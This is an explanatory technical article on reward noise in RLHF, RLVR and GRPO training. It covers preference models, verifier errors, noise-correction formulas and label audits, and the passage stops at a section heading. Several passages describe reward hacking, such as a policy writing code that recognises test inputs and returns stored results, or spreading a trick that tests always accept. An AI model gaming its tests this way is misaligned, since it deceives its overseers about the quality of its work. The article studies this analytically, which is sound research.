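# Reward noise in RLHF and GRPO, and whether automatically measured rewards reduce it

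## Where the reward comes from and what counts as noise

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program using scores. The program produces an output, a number called the reward records how good the output was, and the training procedure changes the program so that outputs with high rewards become more frequent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. The reward may come from a model of what people like, from an automatic check such as a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one), or from a measured quantity such as run time. All of these sources make errors. Reward noise is any difference between the reward a response receives and the reward the designers intended it to receive.

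The language model in training is the policy, and a response that it generates during training is a rollout. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the training of reasoning models to a short cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model towards the correct answers, and go round again over the same questions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the web version of the book's chapter on algorithms, writes the core of the adjustment as a product:

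change in the model's weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(response | prompt)

The right-hand factor is the direction in which to move the weights (the numbers that make up the model) to make this response more probable. Ψ is the response's score. A positive score makes the response more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. The update uses no other information about quality, so a wrong score affects the weights as much as a correct one.

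A small programming task can illustrate most of what goes wrong. Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns each distinct number once, in any order.

### Rewards from preferences

For many requests nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like, but people can recognise the better of two, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (six for four responses, 36 for nine)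 and used them to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, the policy, which is the model being trained, generated responses to some 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored them with no person involved.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that RLHF uses a reward model because human judgment on every rollout would cost too much, and trains it on comparisons between pairs of responses because people's scores are inconsistent. One labeler's seven out of ten may be another's five, yet both may agree on which of two responses is better.

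To turn choices between pairs into a score for a single response, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It gives each response i a score r_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that either one is preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Adding ten to every score changes none of these predictions because they depend only on the difference between scores, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which grows as the rejected response's score rises relative to the chosen one's.

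People can disagree about which of two correct responses to the programming task is better. If one is the single line `return list(set(numbers))` and the other is a ten-line loop with comments and a paragraph of explanation, an experienced programmer may prefer the first and a beginner the second. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such disagreements. Lambert describes it as giving each item a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. Such disagreements are common. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

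There is no answer key, so the dispute leaves open which answer is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values at large. If the labelers' choices between the two programs depend on mood, the reward model receives a weak and contradictory signal. But if most labelers like long explanations, the signal is clear, and the policy will learn to explain at length whether or not the users wanted that.

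### Rewards from checks and measurements

Other tasks do have a key. *Tulu 3*, an openly published training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, to training on them. The recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) keeps the objective of RLHF but puts a verification function in the reward model's place:

v(prompt, response) = α if the response is correct, 0 otherwise

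The developers set α to 10 after pilot runs. Their roughly 30,000 prompts came from two kinds of task. For school and competition mathematics, a program extracted the final answer from the response and compared it with the reference answer. For instructions with a testable constraint, a separate function checked each type of constraint.

A verifier is the program or model that decides whether a response is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they do. Answer checkers compare a final answer with a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, as when a test suite runs a program or a proof assistant checks a proof. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference. The boundary between these and reward models is thin, but a model-based verifier judges whether a response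 is correct rather than which of two responses people would prefer.

RLVR uses one kind of measured reward. Developers obtain measured rewards by running a check or recording an outcome instead of predicting a preference. Run time and user clicks are also measured rewards, though neither has a reference answer to compare against.

The same model can be trained with both RLHF and RLVR. Lambert lists them as separate stages of modern training, with preference tuning mostly shaping style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and RLVR raising performance where answers can be checked. *Tulu 3* used preference tuning first, then RLVR.

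### What GRPO does with a reward

Whatever its source, a raw reward needs a point of comparison before it can serve as Ψ. A program that passes its tests deserves a large push if most attempts fail and hardly any if nearly all succeed. The usual quantity is the advantage: how far a response's reward lies above or below what was to be expected. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates the expected reward with an additional network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and computes

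A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the response receives this same advantage.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the task above and two pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Because each advantage is calculated from the whole group's rewards, an error in one reward also shifts the advantages of the other responses.

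Nothing in the formula depends on where r_i came from, so RLHF and GRPO are not two kinds of reward, though people sometimes contrast them that way. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used a learned reward model to score the 64 responses sampled for each question. The paper presents this as a natural fit, since reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question, and GRPO also compares responses to the same question. *Tulu 3*, which named RLVR, used PPO. Lambert states that all the common algorithms of this family work with either a learned reward model or a verifiable reward. Because GRPO is a way of using rewards, when its training goes well or badly because of noise, the place to look is the reward chosen for it.

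### Kinds of error

A third response to the programming task is a function that drops a number only if it equals the one immediately before it. It correctly turns the list 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 3, but it wrongly returns 3, 1, 3, 2 unchanged. If the test suite contains only sorted lists, the function passes every test and earns full reward. This is a false positive, an incorrect response that gets the reward.

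An engineer who notices the gap might add a test that requires 3, 1, 3, 2 to give 3, 1, 2. The faulty program now fails, as it should, but so does `list(set(numbers))`, which returns 1, 2, 3 and is correct because the prompt allowed any order. Fixing the false positive has created a false negative, a correct response that gets no reward.

In Gupta and Joshi's notation, the false-positive rate ρ+ is the probability that an incorrect response earns the reward, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the probability that a correct response does not. The share of rewards that go to incorrect responses also depends on how good the policy is. If both rates are 10% and the policy solves one problem in ten, then out of 1,000 responses, 90 of the 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 incorrect ones earn the reward, so half the rewards go to incorrect responses. If the policy solves nine problems in ten, the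 same verifier gives only about 1% of its rewards to incorrect responses.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish false verdicts caused by the answer key from those caused by the checker. The key may list only one of several valid answers to a mathematics problem. Even when the key is right, the checker may fail to recognize that two expressions are equal. For example, a program that compares text rejects "0.5" if the key has "1/2". Zhu and Kang regard faults in checkers as engineering problems that developers can often fix, and wrong keys across large datasets as the lasting difficulty. Gupta and Joshi add two more sources of false verdicts, the step that extracts the answer from the response and any access that lets the policy tamper with the verifier.

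For training, the pattern of the errors matters as well as their rate. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. For example, a grading server that flips one verdict in twenty, whatever the program, makes random errors. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the prompt or the response. Both of the test-suite errors above are systematic, because every function that looks only at neighbouring numbers passes on sorted lists, and every function that reorders its output can fail the added test. The policy might therefore learn to preserve the original order, which is harmless but was not requested, or to write the faulty function.

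Preference labels contain both nearly random errors, such as a tired labeler's slips, and systematic ones, such as a general preference for long answers. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" fit rewards learned from preferences less well, because a reward model gives graded scores and its typical error is to score the worse of two responses higher.

### The right target read badly, the wrong target read well

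Suppose the designers also care about speed and reward short run times. The same function takes 41 milliseconds on one run and 47 on the next because the machine is also doing other work, so a slower function may get a shorter time on a single run by chance. Run time is what the designers want to measure, but each measurement includes random variation. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging over a hundred runs reduces the scatter to a tenth of that of a single run.

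The timing harness might instead use a list of five numbers when the users' lists hold a million. A function that compares every number with every other may do as well as any on five numbers but take hours on a million. Averaging repeated timings makes the reward more precise, but it still measures speed on short lists rather than on lists as long as the users'. In everyday speech, only the first case would count as noise. Both count if reward noise is defined as a gap between the received and intended reward, and the second is easier to overlook because repeated measurements agree.

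Preference-based rewards have the same division. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Even perfectly consistent labelers would not have removed this mismatch between the training labels and the researchers' priorities. An answer key doesn't settle what the reward should measure either. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive, even when the checker reads the answer correctly.

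A gap of this kind becomes dangerous when the policy can find it, because the policy may then learn to earn reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. In the programming example, the policy might write a function that recognises the inputs in the test suite and returns stored results. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that behaviour. Random errors can't be exploited, since no feature of a response makes them more likely. RLHF researchers call the same danger over-optimization. The reward model only approximates what people want, so training a policy too far towards higher scores moves it away from that goal. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy moved away from its starting point.

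An automatic check can still reward faulty code. The function above runs exactly as written and passes because someone chose the wrong test inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey's argument that RLVR removes the danger because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. It is true that a policy cannot trick these tools, but the faulty function passes without doing so. An automatic check removes the effect of the labeler's mood, but the reward still depends on what the designer chose to check. That may be a good trade for some tasks and a poor one for others.

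Replacing a reward model with a test suite also changes both the number of errors and the target, so a better policy after the switch does not by itself show that lower noise was the cause. Researchers can separate the two effects only by varying the errors while holding the target fixed, and by judging the result against an oracle reward, the reward that a fully correct verifier would give. The two questions are therefore how much training improves when the reward has fewer errors, and whether automatic checks and measurements are less noisy than preference-based rewards, for code and for other tasks.

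## Theory: how reward errors change what the model learns

The table shows how a single false verdict changes the advantages in the group of eight programs above, two of which are correct.

| Verdicts | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Sum over the correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | +1.73, +1.73 | −0.58 (six) | +3.46 |
| One wrong program accepted | +1.29, +1.29 | +1.29 (one), −0.77 (five) | +2.58 |
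| One correct program rejected | +2.65, −0.38 | −0.38 (six) | +2.27 |

If the checker accepts a wrong program, training reinforces it as strongly as the two correct ones. If the checker rejects a correct program, training discourages it as much as the wrong ones, and the other correct program is reinforced more strongly because passes are rarer. In both cases the update still favours the correct programs overall, but less than it should.

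Checker errors do more harm on harder prompts. If none of the eight programs is correct and the checker accepts one, this false positive gives a wrong program an advantage of +2.65. The policy learns to favor that program, and no correct program offsets the error. If only one program is correct and the checker rejects it, this false negative makes all eight rewards zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

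### Why random errors shrink the signal

Over many updates the errors partly cancel, and theory deals with what remains on average. Suppose the errors are random, with a false-positive rate of ρ+ and a false-negative rate of ρ−. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, combine the two rates in one line:

E[observed reward | true reward] = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × true reward = ρ+ + J × true reward

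E stands for the average, and the true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The formula therefore gives ρ+ for an incorrect response and 1 − ρ− for a correct one. J is Youden's J, a statistic from 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It equals 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts responses at random or accepts everything. A negative J means the checker accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones.

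GRPO next subtracts the group's average reward. If a share s of the responses is correct, that average is ρ+ + J × s in expectation, and the subtraction leaves

J × (true reward − s)

The term ρ+ cancels because it raises every response's expected reward by the same amount. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, J is 0.7. A correct program then receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so a group with two correct programs in eight averages 0.275. The correct programs' expected reward is 0.525 above that average, and the wrong ones' is 0.175 below it. Both differences are 70% of what an error-free checker would give, which is 0.75 and 0.25. A lenient checker therefore does harm only by narrowing the gap between the expected rewards of correct and incorrect responses.

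Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the effect of random errors also depends on how often the policy solves the prompt. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that these errors multiply GRPO's average update on a prompt by J × σ_true / σ_observed, where σ_true and σ_observed are the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards. At the error rates above, the factor is 0.70 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 0.45 for one it solves once in twenty attempts, and 0.36 for one it solves nineteen times in twenty. When nearly every response is correct, error-free rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the effect of a rare failure. Random false negatives increase the standard deviation and remove most of that magnification.

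### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether this weaker signal only delays learning or also changes where it ends. They treat each prompt as a choice among a few recurring ways of solving it, and GRPO as a process that moves probability from approaches with below-average rewards to approaches with above-average ones, much as natural selection changes the make-up of a population. In the simplest version, w is the probability that the policy answers the prompt wrongly, and it changes over training time t as

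dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether w rises or falls. If J is above 0, w falls towards 0. If J is 0, w does not change on average and the policy only drifts by chance. If J is below 0, w rises towards 1 and the model loses whatever skill it had. Because of the squared terms, learning is fastest on prompts of medium difficulty and never starts on a prompt for which the policy never produces a correct response.

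Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that noisy training reaches the same place but takes longer. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. However, their formulas for late training imply that false negatives slow training by a factor that grows as the policy approaches perfection. Without false negatives, the remaining error after t steps eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², but with any false negatives it falls only as 1/t. Cutting the remaining error to a tenth then takes about three times as many steps without false negatives and ten times as many with them.

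The prediction also assumes that nothing limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Many training runs, like that of InstructGPT, penalise distance from a reference model, which is usually that starting point. The usual form is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens only the reward's effect, so the policy ends up closer to where it started. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, for positive J, random errors under a fixed penalty lower the final accuracy, although it stays above the reference model's. Rad and colleagues derive the same kind of balance and add that, for negative J, the penalty prevents complete collapse but still leaves the policy worse than it began.

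How much worse the result is depends on the weight of the penalty, β. In El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis, the final success rate s on a prompt satisfies

s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s₀) / s₀) × exp(−J / (β × σ)))

where s₀ is the reference model's success rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards at s. For a prompt that the reference model solves a quarter of the time, a heavy penalty of β = 1 gives a final rate of 81% with error-free rewards and 57% with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2. At β = 0.1 both exceed 99.9%. The formula supposes that every round of training fully solves its optimisation problem, which real runs do not, but it does reconcile the two papers. With a light penalty random errors mostly cost time, and with a heavy one they also cost accuracy. Cai and colleagues, for comparison, trained with a penalty of 0.001.

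Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated each problem's unit-test result as correct and flipped it at random at chosen rates. They repeated every configuration five times, each for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

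| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Solved at first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results are ordered by J, and the direction of learning reverses near J = 0 as predicted. At J = 0.7 the model gained 5.8 points, 73% of the 8.0 it gained with error-free verdicts. The experiment stopped too early to show whether the runs with noisy verdicts would have caught up, so it supports the prediction about direction better than the one about the final result.

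The factor J / σ in the equation above explains better than J alone why false positives did more damage than false negatives in the two runs at J = 0.3. At 12.8% accuracy, σ is about 0.19 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 if all are false positives, so the equation predicts progress more than twice as fast in the first case. This is because a policy that is mostly wrong gives the checker far more chances for a false positive than for a false negative. The difference disappears once the policy solves half its attempts, and after that false negatives slow progress more. Rad and colleagues connect the result of the two runs with their late-training formulas, but in those formulas it is false negatives that slow learning late in training.

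The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation suggests, since the signal there is only a third as strong as at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. As the model deteriorates, it may write longer responses that hit the length limit, and the training software gives those zero reward. This adds false negatives, which lower J further.

### Correcting for known error rates

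If a developer knows the error rates, the line that defines J can be solved for the true reward. Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both use

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ+) / J

With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A correct response receives the first value 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, which averages to 1. An incorrect response receives 1.29 only 10% of the time, and its average is 0. The corrected reward therefore matches the true reward on average, although no individual value does, and the individual values become more extreme as the checker's error rates rise. With ρ+ = 0.4 and ρ− = 0.5, an observed 1 becomes 6 and an observed 0 becomes −4, so each update depends heavily on chance.

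Standard GRPO also cancels the correction completely, because shifting and stretching all the rewards in a group never changes their standardised values. In the group with two accepted programs out of eight, the corrected rewards average 0.21 and have a standard deviation of 0.62, so the accepted programs again get (1.29 − 0.21) / 0.62 = +1.73. Both papers point out the cancellation and also change the normalisation. Cai and colleagues divide by a fixed or slowly moving scale instead of the group's own standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues mostly use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but skips the division. For ordinary GRPO, they estimate the standard deviation of the true rewards from the variance of the corrected rewards, after subtracting the part that random flips add.

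Even then, the correction restores the average strength of the signal but adds no information about which verdicts are false. If one pair of error rates applies to all prompts, the corrected advantage in Dr. GRPO is the uncorrected one divided by J. At J = 0.7, every advantage grows by a factor of 1.43, including that of a wrong program that was marked correct. A developer could get the same update by raising the learning rate and reducing the KL penalty.

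Cai and colleagues offer a second method, the forward correction, which avoids dividing by J and requires the developer to know only ρ−. It multiplies the update for each accepted response by ρ− and for each rejected one by ρ− − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the running example. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for an incorrect one. On average, the method therefore lowers the probability of incorrect responses, which raises the probability of correct ones because probabilities must add up to 1. The expected direction of the update is the same as with true rewards.

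Cai and colleagues estimated ρ− during training by sending a random tenth of the mathematics answers that a rule-based checker rejected to TinyV, a small language model that judged them again. They based the estimate on the share of rejections that TinyV reversed, assuming that the rule-based checker makes hardly any false positives. Across four models, this procedure raised average first-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over training on the rule-based verdicts alone. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, went from 31.6% to 33.7%. With eight attempts per problem, two models improved and two did slightly worse.

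Repairing the rewards with TinyV's reversals, without the new weights, left three of the four models below the rule-based baseline. The gain therefore came from the changed update. But the forward correction also drops GRPO's group normalisation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing the error rate.

El Mansouri and colleagues report larger gains on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They flipped true verdicts at ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2 and trained with Dr. GRPO. Qwen3-0.6B reached 69.4% without correction, 71.2% with it and 74.3% on error-free rewards. Llama-3.2-1B went from 59.8% without correction to 71.0% with it, above the 65.7% it reached on error-free rewards. They suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser, a constraint that helps a model generalise. But theory gives no reason for a corrected reward to beat the true one, and the published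 scores have no error bars, so some of that gain may be variation between runs. With ordinary GRPO, correcting only the rewards changed a score of 75.7% to 75.4%, while correcting both the rewards and the standard deviation raised it to 77.9%.

The same error rates also hurt some models far more than others. On MATH, a harder set of problems, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 39.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell only from 52.8% to 51.0%. J was 0.7 for both, so J alone is not enough to predict how far a particular model's score will fall.

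El Mansouri and colleagues also ran a more practical test, using existing reward models whose error rates they had to estimate. They held out a fifth of the training problems, planted mistakes in half of the reference answers, and counted how often the reward model misjudged each half. For the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM, they found ρ+ = 0.02 and ρ− = 0.39, and the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. For code, they used RM-Mistral-7B, which accepted 53% of incorrect programs and rejected 23% of correct ones, so J was only 0.24. The correction then added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

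These methods assume that errors are random and that their rates are known. The second assumption is easier to relax. Holding out a fifth of GSM8K gives 747 examples of each kind, enough to guarantee an estimate of J within about a quarter of its true value, and in Dr. GRPO an error in that estimate only makes the update too large or too small. Cai and colleagues found that moderate errors in ρ− had little effect on the forward correction, but the version that divides by J performed worse when they overestimated the rates. However, a rate measured on planted mistakes may differ from the rate on mistakes the policy actually makes, which also bears on whether errors are random.

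### Flipped preference labels

Preference data allow nearly the same calculation. Suppose that 90% of careful judges would prefer response A to response B, and that a random 20% of the recorded labels are flipped. A label then favours A with probability 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. Written for any flip rate f, the relation is

observed preference = f + (1 − 2f) × true preference

This has the same form as the equation for checkers, with both error rates equal to f and J equal to 1 − 2f, which is 0.6 here. At a flip rate of 50% the labels carry no information, and above 50% they favour the worse response.

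*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives what a reward model learns from such labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when label errors lower a preference for A from 0.90 to 0.74, the difference between the two scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A preference of 0.60 becomes 0.56, and the score difference falls from 0.41 to 0.24. The difference therefore shrinks proportionally more for strong preferences than for weak ones. Even a unanimous preference can't produce a difference above 1.39, because 20% of the labels will contradict it. A still scores higher than B in every case.

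Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward model ranks all responses in the true order, the policy that best balances the model's scores against a KL penalty has a higher true reward than the reference model. The theorem does not establish how large the improvement is. If flipped labels shrink the score difference between responses A and B from 2.20 to 1.05, then with a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the odds of A over B are multiplied by less than 3 instead of by 9. Flipped labels therefore have much the same effect as a heavier KL penalty, as do random verifier errors.

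Wang and colleagues also invert the effect. If d is the score difference learned from noisy labels and a = f / (1 − f), the true difference is

log[(e^d − a) / (1 − a × e^d)]

With f = 0.2, a is 0.25, and the formula turns 1.05 back into 2.20. Wang and colleagues build the relation into the reward model's training loss so that it learns the larger difference directly. The ordinary loss changes the reward model most on pairs where its scores strongly contradict the label, and flipped labels often produce such pairs. The modified loss almost ignores these pairs and has the most effect on pairs the model scores almost equally. This protects the reward model from false labels but also makes its own confident mistakes harder to correct.

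Labelers can also err more in one direction than the other. Nishimori and colleagues show that some of this asymmetry is harmless, since anyone can swap the order of two responses and reverse the label. If labelers wrongly favour whichever response comes first, random swapping makes the flip rate equal for both orders. Swapping doesn't correct a bias toward long responses, because it doesn't change which response is longer.

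### Errors that depend on the response

That last example breaks the assumption behind all the results so far. Cai and colleagues show what happens to the forward correction without it. The average update then has an extra term:

Cov(weight, direction of the update | true correctness)

The covariance is zero if, among equally correct responses, the verdict does not depend on what the policy wrote. If the checker accepts wrong answers more often when they open with a certain phrase, the covariance term consistently pushes the policy towards that phrase. A correction based only on the overall false-positive and false-negative rates does not remove this push. Cai and colleagues found that their corrections still helped when the false-negative rate depended on the answer's format, but in that test the false-positive rate was the same for every format, so the policy could not get more wrong answers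 accepted by changing format.

J can be high at the start of training and fall sharply as the policy changes. Suppose that on a hard prompt the policy writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts, and once in 100 attempts writes a wrong program using a trick that the tests always accept. At the start, ρ+ is about 1% and J is about 0.99. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several approaches earn the same reward, the one that was most probable at the start eventually takes all the probability, which here is the trick. By the end, nearly every response is wrong, the tests accept nearly all of them, and ρ+ has risen to almost 100%, although the tests have not changed. Rad and colleagues' equations allow error rates to change over time, but their experiments held them fixed.

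Averaging over prompts can hide a similar problem. If the answer key for one prompt is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer to it, so ρ− is 1 and J equals −ρ+. Once the policy sometimes produces the answer in the key, J is negative for that prompt and training moves the policy away from the correct answer. A data set in which a tenth of the keys are wrong can have an average J near 0.9 and still train the policy toward wrong answers on that tenth. Rescaling all advantages by one average J can't correct the direction of training on those prompts, and Zhu and Kang found that corrections of this type did not fix training on wrong keys.

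The theory also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real policy uses the same weights for all of them. A trick learned on one prompt can therefore spread to others, and reward noise in one subject can lower performance in another. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with random reward errors at J = 0.7 and tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. Its MMLU score fell from 60.7% to 50.0%, while training on error-free rewards left it at 61.1%. The theory's equation predicts slower progress in mathematics but does not account for this loss of general knowledge.

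### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

RLHF researchers studied errors of this kind before the term RLVR existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could query it as often as they liked. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised policies against those. As training went on, the policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose at first and then fell.

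They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted the judge's score with two simple curves:

best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. In these formulas, α describes how useful the reward model is at the start, and β describes how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α / (2β), and further optimisation lowers quality. With larger reward models, the peak is higher and occurs at a larger d. In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the judge's score at a given distance.

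Random error alone would not produce such a fall. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If we pick the highest of many scores, on average half of the winner's lead comes from quality and half from luck, so picking from more responses still raises true quality. Quality can decline only if the reward model's errors grow in the region optimisation moves the policy towards. The labels in this experiment came from a single consistent judge, so cleaning them would not have prevented the decline.

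### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Accuracy is also an incomplete guide to a reward model because researchers usually measure it as the share of response pairs ranked correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues (2025) prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy currently writes, training on it is slow however accurate the ranking. The time needed to raise the true reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. They show that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore raise the true reward more slowly than training on a less accurate one whose scores vary more.

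An algorithm that uses raw reward differences can learn faster from a less accurate reward model if that model separates good and bad responses by a wider margin. For example, one reward model might always score a good response above a bad one, but by only 0.02 points, while another separates them by a full point but gets the order wrong a fifth of the time. The good response leads by an average of 0.02 points under the first model and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under the second, so the algorithm initially learns thirty times faster from the second. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would scale the small difference up to full size, but it would also amplify any random fluctuation in the scores.

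The variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so Razin and colleagues conclude that a reward model that works well for training one policy may fail with another. Automatic checks have the same limitation. An error-free pass-or-fail reward has variance s × (1 − s), where s is the policy's success rate, so the variance is zero when the policy always fails or always succeeds.

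## Audits: how often preference labels, tests and judges are wrong

The formulas above require error rates, which auditors estimate by comparing a sample of rewards with a judgement they trust more, such as a larger test suite or a panel of engineers. Their figures are hard to compare because the denominators differ. ρ+ is a share of incorrect responses and ρ− is a share of correct ones, but some auditors report the share of accepted responses that are wrong, and others report the share of tasks with faulty tests.

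### Preference labels

The simplest measure of noise in preference labels is how often labelers agree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, which has two very different possible explanations. Perhaps every pair contains one better response, and each labeler independently picks the wrong one with probability f. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − f)² + f² = 0.73

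and f is 0.16. Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people prefer one response and 16% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random then also agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time.

More careful labelers would make fewer mistakes, but they would still disagree where their tastes differ. Whether the minority's labels then count as errors depends on whose preferences the designers meant to follow. Asking the same labeler about the same pair of responses on different days would help separate mistakes from tastes, because mistakes should vary more from day to day.

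*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated label noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags an example when a model not trained on it confidently predicts a different label. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 48% of those in SHP, which Stanford researchers built from Reddit votes. It flagged far fewer in HelpSteer (3.6%, annotated by people), UltraFeedback (6.1%, annotated by a language model) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1.4%, annotated by both).

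Pan and colleagues' 39% figure for HH-RLHF estimates how many labels conflict with a model's predictions, and some of those labels are probably right. If they were all random flips, J would be only 0.22, and the same assumption for SHP gives 0.04, which would make SHP almost worthless for training. The conflicts may instead arise because Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate example with its own score, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two responses won. A poor answer that beat a worse one is labelled a winner, and Cleanlab may flag it even though the labeler chose correctly. This problem doesn't affect HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where responses are rated individually.

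Cleanlab can also miss errors. If labelers consistently favour long answers, the model learns to predict that preference and the labels look clean. The low rate for UltraFeedback could mean that its annotations are accurate or only that the language model producing them was consistent.

### Answer keys and answer checkers

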